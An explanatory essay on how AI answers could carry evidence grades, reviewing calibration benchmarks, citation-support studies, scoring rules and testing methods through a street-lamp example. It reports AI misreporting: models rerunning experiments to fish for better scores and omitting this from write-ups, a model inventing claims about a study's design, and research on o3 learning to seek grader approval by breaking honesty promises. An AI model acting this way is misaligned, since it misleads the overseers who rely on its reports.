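The linear classifier seems mostly to have learned which vocabulary goes with which source, and the study's controls make it doubtful that the models encode the strength of evidence without expressing it. A classifier that used only the words of the claims, without any language model, scored 78.9, and adding the activations lowered its score. When the linear classifier was trained on two grading frameworks and tested on a third, it scored 52.0, which is about chance. The smallest model also gave the best result, 75.7, which would be odd if the classifier were detecting medical knowledge.

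The labels are also a problem. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 (96%) came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of randomized trials. Software had scored each trial's risk of bias, and the study labelled the best band "moderate", the middle band "low" and the worst "very low". These labels rate single trials relative to others in the database, not a body of evidence. A model that correctly recalled ten other trials confirming a finding might answer "high" and be marked wrong. It is also hard to see how anyone could judge a trial's risk of bias from one sentence about its results.

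The accuracy comparison also makes the classifier look better than it is. The classifier was right 47% of the time, about 25 percentage points more than the models' stated grades. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were graded "low", so answering "low" every time would have been right 49% of the time. Unlike the models, the classifier could learn from its training data how common each grade was. The near-zero correlation is stronger evidence against the stated grades because it doesn't depend on knowing how common each grade is.

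The study gives good reason to distrust a grade from a small open model that is given only a claim and can't look anything up. It didn't test the leading commercial models or measure how much reading the trials first would help. Programs that start from the evidence have done better at reproducing GRADE ratings.

### How good are stated probabilities?

Probabilities are easier to test because questions with known answers are plentiful. A common measure is the Brier score:

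score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a model gives that its answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given a 90% probability of being right scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The scores are averaged over many answers, and a lower average is better.

On average, this score rewards honesty. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states r, the expected score is

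p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = p × (1 − p) + (r − p)²

The last term is zero only when r equals p. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.21 when it gives a probability of 70%, 0.27 when it gives 95%, and 0.25 when it gives 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if misstating a probability never improves the expected score.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some needed careful arithmetic, and others were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367.

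Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. A perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than that. One that always says 70% and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21, though it is far more useful than the guesser. But a calibrated model's expected score is never above 0.25, the maximum of p × (1 − p), so Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show serious miscalibration.

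Newer models can be badly overconfident on office work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 83% of the time. Its stated confidence never went below 90%, so it did little to identify the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 did much better. On answers where it stated at least 90% confidence, its average confidence was 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. After Sánchez mixed in irrelevant files, its average confidence on such answers was 93.5% and it was right 88.9% of the time.

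The automatic grader sometimes marked a right answer wrong because its date or amount was in an unexpected format, which makes every model look more overconfident than it is. Across the six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong on the harder version had a stated confidence of at least 80%. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

In a harder test based on laboratory work, *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) had models measure the thermal properties of a simulated material. Each model designed its own heating experiments, fitted the results with a supplied simulator, and gave a range for each property that it was 95% sure contained the true value. In 38 of the 93 tasks, the simulator left out some real physics, such as the effect of a glued joint in the sample. The fit could then look nearly perfect and still give the wrong conductivity.

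| Model at its default setting | How often its 95% ranges contained the truth when physics was missing |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% |

Current models generally did well when the physics was right, even if the data were weak, but their confidence was unreliable when an assumption behind the whole analysis was wrong.

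Astra succeeded with precise answers. Its typical estimate was off by 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus, and its ranges were about as wide as Opus's or narrower. Astra and Fable designed experiments in which the flawed simulator was still accurate, for example by heating the sample gently. Even when Opus noticed the flaw and named the missing effect, its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time.

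Weston and colleagues scored the ranges with another proper rule, which adds the width of a range to 40 times the distance by which it misses the truth, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores are better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, a wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a narrow range that misses, 1.15 to 1.25, scores 8.66. Asking the models for wider ranges didn't improve their scores. Extra reasoning improved Opus's score more than tenfold, but the Claude 5.5 models needed 13 to 31 times as much reasoning. That suggests the models were overconfident here mainly because they hadn't done the checking that would have revealed the error, and better wording can't fix that.

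### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A model could state one probability and make choices that fit a different one. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this with four medical diagnosis tasks. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide.

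If a model's stated probability reflects all the information that guides its diagnosis, knowing the diagnosis as well shouldn't help anyone predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of having a disease but diagnoses it in only twenty, and those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Its diagnoses then contain information that the 30% left out.

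Yamin and colleagues found that every model's choices, on every task, contained some information that its stated probabilities left out. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. So the stronger models' probabilities left out little. Their choices also mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. These tests can't rule out that a model misreports its probabilities and makes choices that match the misreported ones.

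The models' probabilities were less consistent with one another. A model's probability, like an intelligence analyst's estimate, should equal the weighted average of the probabilities it might give after learning one more fact. The models typically deviated from this rule more than a statistical model fitted to the true frequencies did.

A model may also abandon a confident answer when a user objects. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally gave higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, but it was extremely prone to changing its answer when told it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro was much more stable. Someone who is 95% sure should sometimes defer to an expert, but not to a stranger who offers no reason. If a model abandons a 95% answer because of an unexplained objection, the user can't tell whether its stated confidence meant anything.

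### Do cited pages support the sentences?

A citation can point to the right page and still not fully support the claim. If a review concludes that balance classes "may reduce falls" and a chatbot cites it for "balance classes prevent injuries", the chatbot has dropped the hedge and changed the outcome from falls to injuries. The page supports part of the claim, so a reader who skims it will probably think the citation is fine.

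In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check answers from four AI search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The first figure is lower partly because sentences without a citation counted as unsupported.

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from its sources, and that nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements occurred independently, only 17% of five-statement answers would have none (0.7⁵). More than half of the actual answers had none, so if answers were typically about that long, the unsupported statements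 must have been concentrated in some of them. Both studies tested systems that are now old, so current rates may be quite different.

Sánchez argues that a citation is only a pointer that the model asserts, and asks instead for "receipts", meaning pointers to an exact place in a fixed file that an outsider can check. An incident during drafting shows why. Claude Fable 5, which was helping with the paper, presented accurate tables of results and three invented claims about how the study was built, all in the same tone. Anyone who had checked the numbers and found them correct would have had more reason to trust the invented claims. This single case doesn't show how often such things happen.

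Even a perfect citation checker would establish only whether a sentence matches its source, which is the third of the user's questions. The source could still be weak, such as a partisan website or a trial with ten patients.

### What goes wrong when a system grades itself?

A second person can catch a mistake if they don't share it. Suppose a model makes 100 claims and 20 are wrong, ten through careless slips and ten because it learned something false in training. If the model checked its own claims, it might catch eight of the slips. But it would probably approve the other ten for the same reason that it made them, so 12 errors would remain. An independent checker that caught 80% of both kinds would leave four.

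A model from another company may share the false belief, much as AI judges share errors. Sánchez found that the six models, all from different companies, tended to fail on the same questions. Their failures had an average correlation of 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under the provisional regrading. A checker that reads the cited page is more likely to catch a false belief, because the page may contradict it.

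Models can also be overconfident in an answer because it appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models by showing them a multiple-choice question with an answer and asking how sure they were that it was right. The same answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. On average, the models were 18 points more confident in the answer presented as their own when they gave a percentage, and 27 points more when they chose from a verbal scale. The gap ranged from about 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 for Qwen3 30B.

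The models hadn't necessarily chosen these answers, so the effect comes from the label and not from a preference for their own style. One possible remedy is to present the claim as someone else's before asking for a grade. This improved calibration in the experiment, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong and anything that lowered confidence tended to improve calibration. If most of a model's answers are right, relabelling them could make it underconfident. Relabelling also doesn't correct false beliefs, which the model will approve whoever seems to have written them.

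Readers can use a GRADE panel's reasons to adjust its rating, but they can do the same with a model's reasons only if those reasons influenced its grade. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' explanations were often rationalizations made up afterwards. A tester can check a reason by changing the facts behind it. If a model's stated reason for a "low" grade is that the trial had only 40 participants, the tester can change the number to 4,000 and ask for a new grade and reason. If the grade stays the same but the stated reason changes, the first reason probably didn't produce the grade.

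Some evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence comes from a separate process from the one that tracks its errors. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises work in which researchers could read both the confidence a model would state and how well calibrated it was from its activations, but found the two signals in unrelated directions. A model's activations may therefore contain useful information about its errors that is not reflected in the percentage it writes.

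### When every sentence is true but the report misleads

The problem is worse when a system produces the evidence as well as the claim. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI describe how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU hours to invent a better training method for language models. The benchmark was a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's didn't improve performance.

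Both models' write-ups gave too favourable an impression of their results. Each model had repeated nearly identical training runs, and the best of several runs can score well by chance. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

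Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely mentioned the existing work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but they note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue.

This resembles publication bias, except that the missing results are in one project's own logs. Grading the sentences one by one wouldn't catch the omission, since the best score was real and a citation to the log would support it. A grader would need to see every run, including the omitted ones, and ideally wouldn't be the system that chose what to omit.

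Leniency can also come from honest mistakes. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, describes an agent that accepted a results table without a required column because the information existed elsewhere. The agent also got the direction of a calibration result wrong. The paper treats these as specific checking errors that did not invalidate all of the agent's experiments.

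### Can training make the grades honest?

The ordinary training that turns language models into chat assistants seems to make their stated confidence less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 16 points larger afterward, even though the models answered slightly more questions correctly. Part of the cause may be the reward models that score answers during training. Earlier work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that reward models often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are right.

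The obvious remedy is to reward a model for good grades, but the choice of reward matters. Suppose a developer penalises the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then has an expected penalty of

0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × r = 0.7 − 0.4 × r

Suppose a model is trained to minimize the average distance between its stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For claims that are true 70% of the time, that average is 0.42 if the model says 70% and 0.30 if it says 100%, so training would teach it to exaggerate. Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, removes that incentive.

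However, even when it works as intended, a proper scoring rule rewards a model for predicting the grader's verdicts, whether or not they are correct. Suppose an AI grader is fooled by fluent writing and approves 90% of a certain kind of answer, though only 70% are true. A model that gives these answers a 90% probability of being true gets an expected Brier score of 0.09, while one that gives the accurate figure of 70% gets 0.13, which is worse.

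Models seem able to learn to pursue the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training. A model that pursues the right result and one that pursues the grader's approval behave alike as long as the grader rewards the right result. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped.

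They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behavior therefore depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training.

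Højmark and colleagues didn't study evidence grades, and no one has used these exact versions as a product. But the same pressure would apply to a model trained to grade its own claims. If reviewers like to see a few "low" ratings among the "high" ones, a model could learn to include some without assigning them to the claims that deserve them.

Telling a model about a scoring rule is a much weaker step than training it on one. Researchers can pay people for good forecasts, but it is unclear what would serve as a similar incentive for a model. When Yamin and colleagues told models that squared error would decide their score, the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question, while those from Llama 4 Scout changed more.

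Scoring rules also suit some of the three tasks better than others. They work well for probabilities if someone knows the right answers. A rating of "low certainty" can't be checked against an outcome, so a developer would probably have to train the model on human reviewers' ratings. Reviewers often differ by a level, and the model could score well by imitating their habits. It is easier to train a model to judge honestly whether a citation supports a claim, because a developer can delete the supporting passage from the cited page, which changes the right answer from "yes" to "no" regardless of what any grader prefers.

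## What could a graded AI answer take from these schemes, and how would it be tested?

Suppose a town councillor asks an AI assistant whether replacing the town's orange street lamps with white LED lamps would reduce road injuries at night. The assistant finds five sources. A 2026 preprint, which no journal has reviewed yet, covers 80 streets and reports 18% fewer night-time injuries on those with white lamps. Three news stories take the 18% figure from the preprint. A 2014 government report covers 320 streets and gives a drop of only 2%, which could easily be due to chance.

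An assistant that counts sources might answer, "White lamps reduce night-time injuries (high confidence, five sources)." A record that borrows from intelligence analysis and medicine could look like this instead:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On average, switching to white LED lamps cuts night-time road injuries by at least 5% |
| Likelihood | 30% to 50% |
| Support | Low |
| Reasons for lowering | Towns put the new lamps first on streets that had just had a bad year; the two studies disagree, perhaps because the 2014 lamps were dimmer |
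| Origins | Two: the preprint and the government report. The news stories add nothing to the preprint |
| How each source knows | Both research teams counted injuries themselves; nobody outside has reviewed the preprint |
| What would change this | Injury counts from before the bad year; a national evaluation of 60 towns, due in 2028 |

A councillor might replace every street lamp after reading "high confidence, five sources", but try the new lamps on a few streets first after reading the record.

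### Tracing sources to their origins

The list of origins has the strongest case for borrowing, because leaving it out can change the answer. Statisticians usually combine estimates by weighting each one by 1 / (standard error)². If the standard error is 8 percentage points for the preprint and 4 for the larger government study, the government study gets four times the weight:

combined reduction = (1 × 18% + 4 × 2%) / (1 + 4) = 5.2%

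If both studies are unbiased and nobody had a prior view, the chance that the true reduction is at least 5% is about 52%. Now suppose the assistant treats the three news stories as three more studies. The preprint's result then gets four times its proper weight, the combined reduction becomes 10%, and the chance rises to 96%. (The record's likelihood is below 52% because injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whatever the lamps.)

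Some AI models treat copies of a report as further confirmation of it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on false claims about invented people, so the models had only the reports to go on. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when it saw a single report and 71% when it saw three identical copies from different outlets. Phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, as news stories about a preprint usually are.

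Warning labels on the copies are unreliable. When the reports came with a note that they were all from one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, true or false. It had accepted most claims that came with a single report, so it seems to have treated the note as a reason for distrust instead of counting the copies as one report. Removing the copies before the model weighs the evidence worked better. In a simulated news stream, showing the model only the earliest report from each group of copies cut its acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and its acceptance of true claims by at most about 4 points.

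Copies are hard to find. Software that compares wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that an AI model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues then looked for articles that added few new names, numbers or quotations. This caught 91% of one model's rewrites, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists who rework a press release usually add details of their own. The three stories about street lamps would probably go undetected, so the assistant would have to check where each journalist got the 18% figure.

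An AI system that grades its own claims also can't discard all news stories. Under the rules in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), a report that only relays evidence adds no origin, but a mixed report, which relays old evidence and includes some of its own, can add one. If one reporter had also collected injury counts from a neighbouring town, the lamp record should list three origins.

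Tracing reports to their origins can improve estimates considerably. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a simulation in which 16 reports all came from one origin. Ranges calculated as if the reports were independent contained the truth 40% of the time, compared with 86% for ranges that accounted for the common origin. The difference disappeared when each report had its own origin.

Teaching a model to avoid repetition can also make it miss other evidence. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to stop revisiting evidence from the same origin. Its accuracy on invented claims rose by 41.5 percentage points, but its accuracy on real scientific claims fell. When six origins were available, it reached only about a third of them, whereas the untrained model had reached more than four-fifths, so an assistant trained this way might never open the government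 report.

### One field for each question

The fields for source, support and likelihood record different things, and both intelligence analysis and medicine have had trouble when they mixed them. American intelligence agencies therefore state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. Even then, readers tend to infer a lower probability from low confidence, so a column of ratings could confuse them further.

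One fix is to state that the likelihood already allows for the listed weaknesses, so that the councillor doesn't lower it again because of them. The likelihood should also be attached to a claim that someone could check, with a threshold such as "at least 5%". "White lamps improve safety" has no threshold, so no later study could clearly prove it wrong.

The support grade is still useful when the likelihood is near the middle of the scale. The councillor can see from it that the 2028 evaluation could change the estimate a lot, which is a reason to wait.

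A grade also has to come from reading the sources, since small open models given only the claim graded evidence no better than chance. Reading them takes time and money, and the assistant needs access to the full text.

### A grade for "cannot be judged"

The Admiralty Code's F and 6, which mean that a source's reliability and a claim's truth can't be judged, are worth borrowing because an assistant often can't open a source or finds nothing relevant. If it has to choose between "supported" and "unsupported", it will mark down claims just because it doesn't have the evidence for them.

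In *GroundedGEO*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage with product listings. They lowered a listing's rank when its claims had no support in a fixed packet of evidence, such as buyers' reviews and certification records. With complete packets and correct labels, this never pushed an honest listing out of the top three. When they removed the supporting records but left the sellers' claims unchanged, the rate at which honest listings fell out of the top three rose by about 31 percentage points.

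An AI answer should explain why it gives this grade. The councillor learns something about the state of research from "I searched and found no study", but nothing from "I could not open the study". The grade should also be kept off the ordered scale, because army captains tended to treat a source graded F as a bad one.

The risk is that an assistant will decline to judge too often, since it could avoid every mistake by never judging anything. Even honest refusals leave questions unanswered. Einarsson and colleagues found that the Icelandic service answered the question 48.5% of the time when it drew only on its expert-written archive, compared with 91.5% with web search. Anyone who reports how often an assistant's grades are right should therefore also report how often it declined to give one.

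### Rules and reasons, claim by claim

GRADE rates each outcome separately, and an AI answer could grade each claim separately too. The evidence on white lamps might be good for electricity costs and poor for injuries, so one grade for the whole answer would mislead the councillor about at least one of them. But a long answer may contain 50 claims, and few people will read 50 grades. It seems better to grade only the claims that could change what the reader does.

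Another option is to narrow a claim when the evidence falls short, as *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes. Under its proposal, a research system outputs each claim with its strength, the conditions under which it applies, and its status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". "White lamps cut injuries" could become "injuries fell on the streets that got white lamps", which the preprint supports well. The councillor would still need to know whether the lamps caused the fall, so narrowing can't replace the judgment on that question.

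Grades for single claims also don't show what the answer left out, as with the two AI models' reports on their own experiments. So the lamp record needs its list of origins and disagreements as well as a grade.

Explicit rules should make the grades more consistent. Xia and colleagues used five labels for claims in product listings:

- an independent source supports the claim
- a listing record documents it as fact
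- only the seller asserts it
- nothing in the packet supports it
- nobody can settle it from the packet

Two people who applied these labels to 370 claims agreed with a kappa of 0.83, far above the usual figures for GRADE. Their task was easier, since they compared one claim with a fixed packet and didn't have to weigh a set of studies. None of the final labels was "nobody can settle it", so the result doesn't show whether people would agree on when to use that label.

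Models did much worse under the same rules. Xia and colleagues had required a kappa of at least 0.60 with the human labels, and the best of three models reached 0.44. The models missed between 18% and 73% of the unsupported claims. When the best model called a claim unsupported, it was right 94% of the time, so its errors were mostly unsupported claims it had accepted, which favoured the seller. Clear rules evidently don't stop a model from misreading the evidence. Ordinary software can still apply the final steps without error, as in the GRADE group's tool, GRADErater.

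Finally, the record should give a reason each time a level is lowered, so that a reader who disagrees can restore it. If the councillor learns that the towns in the preprint chose their streets by lottery, the main objection to the preprint no longer applies. The reasons should be short, since longer explanations mainly made readers of AI answers more confident.

### What transfers badly

The letter in the Admiralty Code depends on a source's past reports. Intelligence officers may know one informant for years, but an AI assistant reads thousands of pages whose authors it can't identify, so most would get an F, the grade for sources whose reliability can't be judged.

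A website's general reputation is a poor guide to the reliability of its individual pages. Einarsson and colleagues' reviewers flagged the Icelandic news portal Vísir eight times, although 61% of the public rates it as independent. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public. A single grade for Vísir would have been wrong about either those pieces or the newsroom's own work. A public body that keeps a list of approved sites would also gain editorial power over what citizens read, which is why Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting users choose which sites an answer may draw on.

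It is easier to judge how a page's author came to know something, as British police now do with their information scale. The lamp record therefore notes that both research teams counted the injuries themselves. In the Icelandic study, 15 of the 77 comments on flagged web pages were complaints that the answer had cited a secondary report when a primary source was available. An assistant could often fix that without knowing the author's record.

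GRADE's starting levels also work poorly outside medicine. Neither lamp study was a randomized trial, so under GRADE the evidence would start at low and probably drop to very low because the studies disagree. Most evidence about street lamps, school timetables or tax rules would end up near the bottom. That might be right for some of it, but the grades would do little to help anyone choose between claims. For other claims, study design is irrelevant. If the councillor asks when the government published its report, the title page is enough evidence.

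The lamp record uses a different rule. The grade starts at high if somebody measured the outcome directly, then drops one level for each serious weakness. The choice of streets and the disagreement each lower it by one level, which gives "low". This rule may well be too generous, and it doesn't work for questions about law or history. An assistant that covers many subjects would need separate starting rules for different kinds of claim, and developers would have to test each one.

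A named analyst's accountability is perhaps the hardest thing to replace. A customer can call the analyst who wrote "likely" and ask why, and an analyst who is often wrong may lose influence or a job. A model has no job to lose, so the nearest equivalent is a company that publishes how often claims with each grade turn out to be true and takes responsibility for the results. But the figures apply to one version of the assistant, and an update may make them obsolete.

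### A grader that did not write the answer

Models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own, so having a second model grade the answer is a sensible precaution. Microsoft sells something similar. It says that in the Critique mode of its Researcher assistant, one of OpenAI's GPT models writes a report, and Anthropic's Claude then checks and improves it, with attention to reputable sources and clear citations. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot gets Critique and Council modes* (2026) reports that Critique beat a Perplexity system built on Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.88% in overall research quality on the DRACO benchmark. That result compares whole products, so it doesn't show how much the second model contributed. It also measures the quality of reports, not how well a grader can tell good claims from bad ones.

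In this arrangement, Claude improves the first model's draft, so if it also graded the claims, it would partly be grading its own work. A grader should instead receive the claim and the sources, without the first model's grade, and should not edit the text.

Another Microsoft mode, Model Council, runs GPT and Claude separately on the same question, keeps both reports and adds a summary that compares them. This could expose a disagreement that a single report would not show. However, if both models read the same three news stories, their agreement adds no evidence about street lamps. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem when AI agents share a model family, a set of documents or a tool.

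Using a second grader adds another pass to every question. Einarsson and colleagues think this could be worthwhile for a public service, whose value depends on people trusting it. It probably isn't worthwhile for a simple question, such as how to boil an egg.

### When a check can replace the grade

Some claims don't need a grade because anyone can check them. If an assistant states a theorem and has a computer-checked proof, it should show the exact formal statement, the proof file and the checker's result instead of a grade such as "high support". The reader still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the English sentence, because a computer can correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem.

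Amazon's cloud service offers a commercial version of this, in which software translates an AI answer into formal logic and tests it against a company's rules. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the software returns "valid" or "invalid" only if its confidence in the translation reaches a set threshold. Below that, it marks the translation as ambiguous and gives no verdict. This is a good use of "cannot be judged", because the translation is the uncertain step and the logic after it is exact.

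Parts of the lamp answer can be checked this way too. The assistant can show the calculation that gives 5.2%, for the councillor to rerun, and the sentence in the preprint that contains the 18%. Neither would establish that white lamps caused the fall in injuries, so that claim still needs a judgment.

### What existing products label

Google's Gemini app has offered a "double-check" button that searches the web for content about each statement. According to Google's help page, a green highlight means the search found content that's likely similar to the statement. An orange highlight means it found likely different content or nothing relevant. A statement has no highlight if there was too little information to evaluate it or if it wasn't meant as a fact.

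The orange label therefore covers both contradiction and absence of evidence, which is much like treating an unknown source as a bad one. Three news stories that repeat the 18% would probably give the preprint's claim a green label, although they add no evidence for it. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* also warns that content marked as similar may contradict Gemini's statement.

The academic search tool Consensus sorts papers by whether they answer a question with "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no", and shows the percentage of papers with each answer on a "Consensus Meter". It also colours citations by these labels. Icons show whether it read the full text or only the abstract, which is useful because a grade based only on an abstract deserves less trust. *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (Tay, 2025) describes the meter as a form of vote counting, which gives a study of 50 people the same weight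 as one of 5,000 and ignores effect sizes.

An example from the SMU Libraries in Singapore shows how this can mislead. On whether chess lessons improve children's school results, the meter counted seven studies for "yes", two for "possibly", four for "mixed" and four for "no". None of the seven was a randomized trial, systematic review or meta-analysis, and the studies of those types tended to be negative. The librarians concluded that the evidence pointed to no causal effect, even though "yes" was the most common result. Consensus displayed the study types, which let them notice this, but a reader who looked only at the percentages would have missed it.

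The best evidence for a display of this kind comes from a research prototype presented in *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The prototype split each sentence of an AI answer into claims and showed how many passages supported or contradicted each one, but gave no overall grade. It also separated first-hand evidence from passages that cited other work, and users could open the cited work within the display.

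Fifteen graduate and medical students spent ten minutes studying one claim with this display and ten minutes studying another with a chatbot that could answer questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory. An outside grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.0 after the display and 2.9 after the chatbot. The students also described the effects more precisely and faithfully after using the display.

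That is encouraging for the list of origins in the lamp record, but the study was small and its participants were used to reading papers. The system was also too slow for everyday use, and the researchers had to look up some sources by hand. The system was less accurate at separating first-hand from second-hand evidence than at telling support from contradiction. It also examined only the sources the answer already cited, so the display would have shown no disagreement if the assistant had never found the government report.

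### The case for plain sentences

A sceptic could accept all this and still leave out the grades. The lamp answer might simply read:

"A 2026 preprint found 18% fewer night-time injuries on streets with white lamps, but towns had put the lamps where injuries had just peaked. A larger government study in 2014 found almost no difference. I would try white lamps on a few streets before replacing all the existing ones."

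With links to the two studies, this gives the councillor most of what is in the record, and it may be easier to use. "Low" doesn't show which weakness matters, and trained raters often disagree about neighbouring levels. In the experiment on glasses and covid-19, everyday wording worked better than GRADE's phrases. The range of 30% to 50% may also be falsely precise. The assistant calculated 52% and then judged how much to subtract, and nobody has shown that it makes such judgments well.

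These are strong points for short answers. But plain sentences work only if the assistant mentions the right things. It could describe the preprint accurately, link to it and leave out the government report, and every sentence would be true. A fixed record makes that omission easier to spot, because the field for disagreement would be empty or wrong. Standard labels also let someone count how often claims with each label turn out to be true, which is much harder when the wording differs every time. And in an answer with 50 claims, labels can help a reader with little time decide which ones to check.

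As a compromise, the assistant could show the councillor the plain sentences and keep the record one click away. Most people won't click, so the sentences have to include anything that could change the decision. The developer could still use the records for testing. In long answers, the assistant could mark only the weak claims, but readers tend to assume that unmarked claims have good evidence, so the assistant would have to check those too.

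### How to test a graded assistant

A tester could first give the assistant the same sources ten times and record how often it gives the same grades. Any variation must then come from the grading. The tester could then let the assistant search afresh each time, which adds the variation from finding different sources.

The test should use the exact product that people will use, because a test of one setup may reveal little about another. The Icelandic service never cited the national broadcaster, but the same model cited it 50 times in a separate experiment with the same questions and almost the same instructions. The main differences were the citation format the researchers asked for and a gap of a few days between the runs.

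The tester can then change one fact at a time and check whether the right field changes:

| Change to the lamp case | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Ten more news stories repeat the 18% | Keep two origins and the same likelihood |
| A reporter adds injury counts from another town | List a third origin |
| The preprint's towns chose their streets by lottery | Remove that reason and raise the support |
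| The government report becomes unavailable | List one origin and no disagreement |
| Only a headline remains | Answer "cannot be judged" |

Wang and colleagues' benchmark works in a similar way. It starts with one origin that supports a claim and one that opposes it, so the correct verdict is "mixed". Repeating the supporting evidence five times shouldn't change the verdict, but five separate supporting origins should change it to "supported". The benchmark also repeats the opposing evidence, so that a model can't pass just by being sceptical. In one of these tests, an 8-billion-parameter model counted five origins where there was only one.

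The tester should also vary which models write and grade the answers, and include some runs in which a model grades its own answers. If a grader approves false claims mainly when it makes the same mistake as the writer, rewording its instructions probably won't help.

Trained people should grade a sample of the same records, with at least three people grading each one. They should practice on other cases first, then grade separately before they see the assistant's grades. In the Icelandic study, only 82 of the 449 answers were scored by more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source on just six, too few to tell how reliable the flags were. The tester should also report raw agreement alongside kappa.

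Human agreement can't show that the grades are right, so the most important step is to follow the claims up. Suppose the tester picks 200 claims graded "high" at random, and people who don't know the grades later find that 184 held up. The rate is 184 / 200 = 92%, and the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 0.038

or about 4 percentage points either way. This assumes that the claims are independent. If they came from 50 answers with four claims each, and errors within an answer had a correlation of 0.3, the 200 claims would be worth only about 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 105 independent ones. The margin would then be about 5 points.

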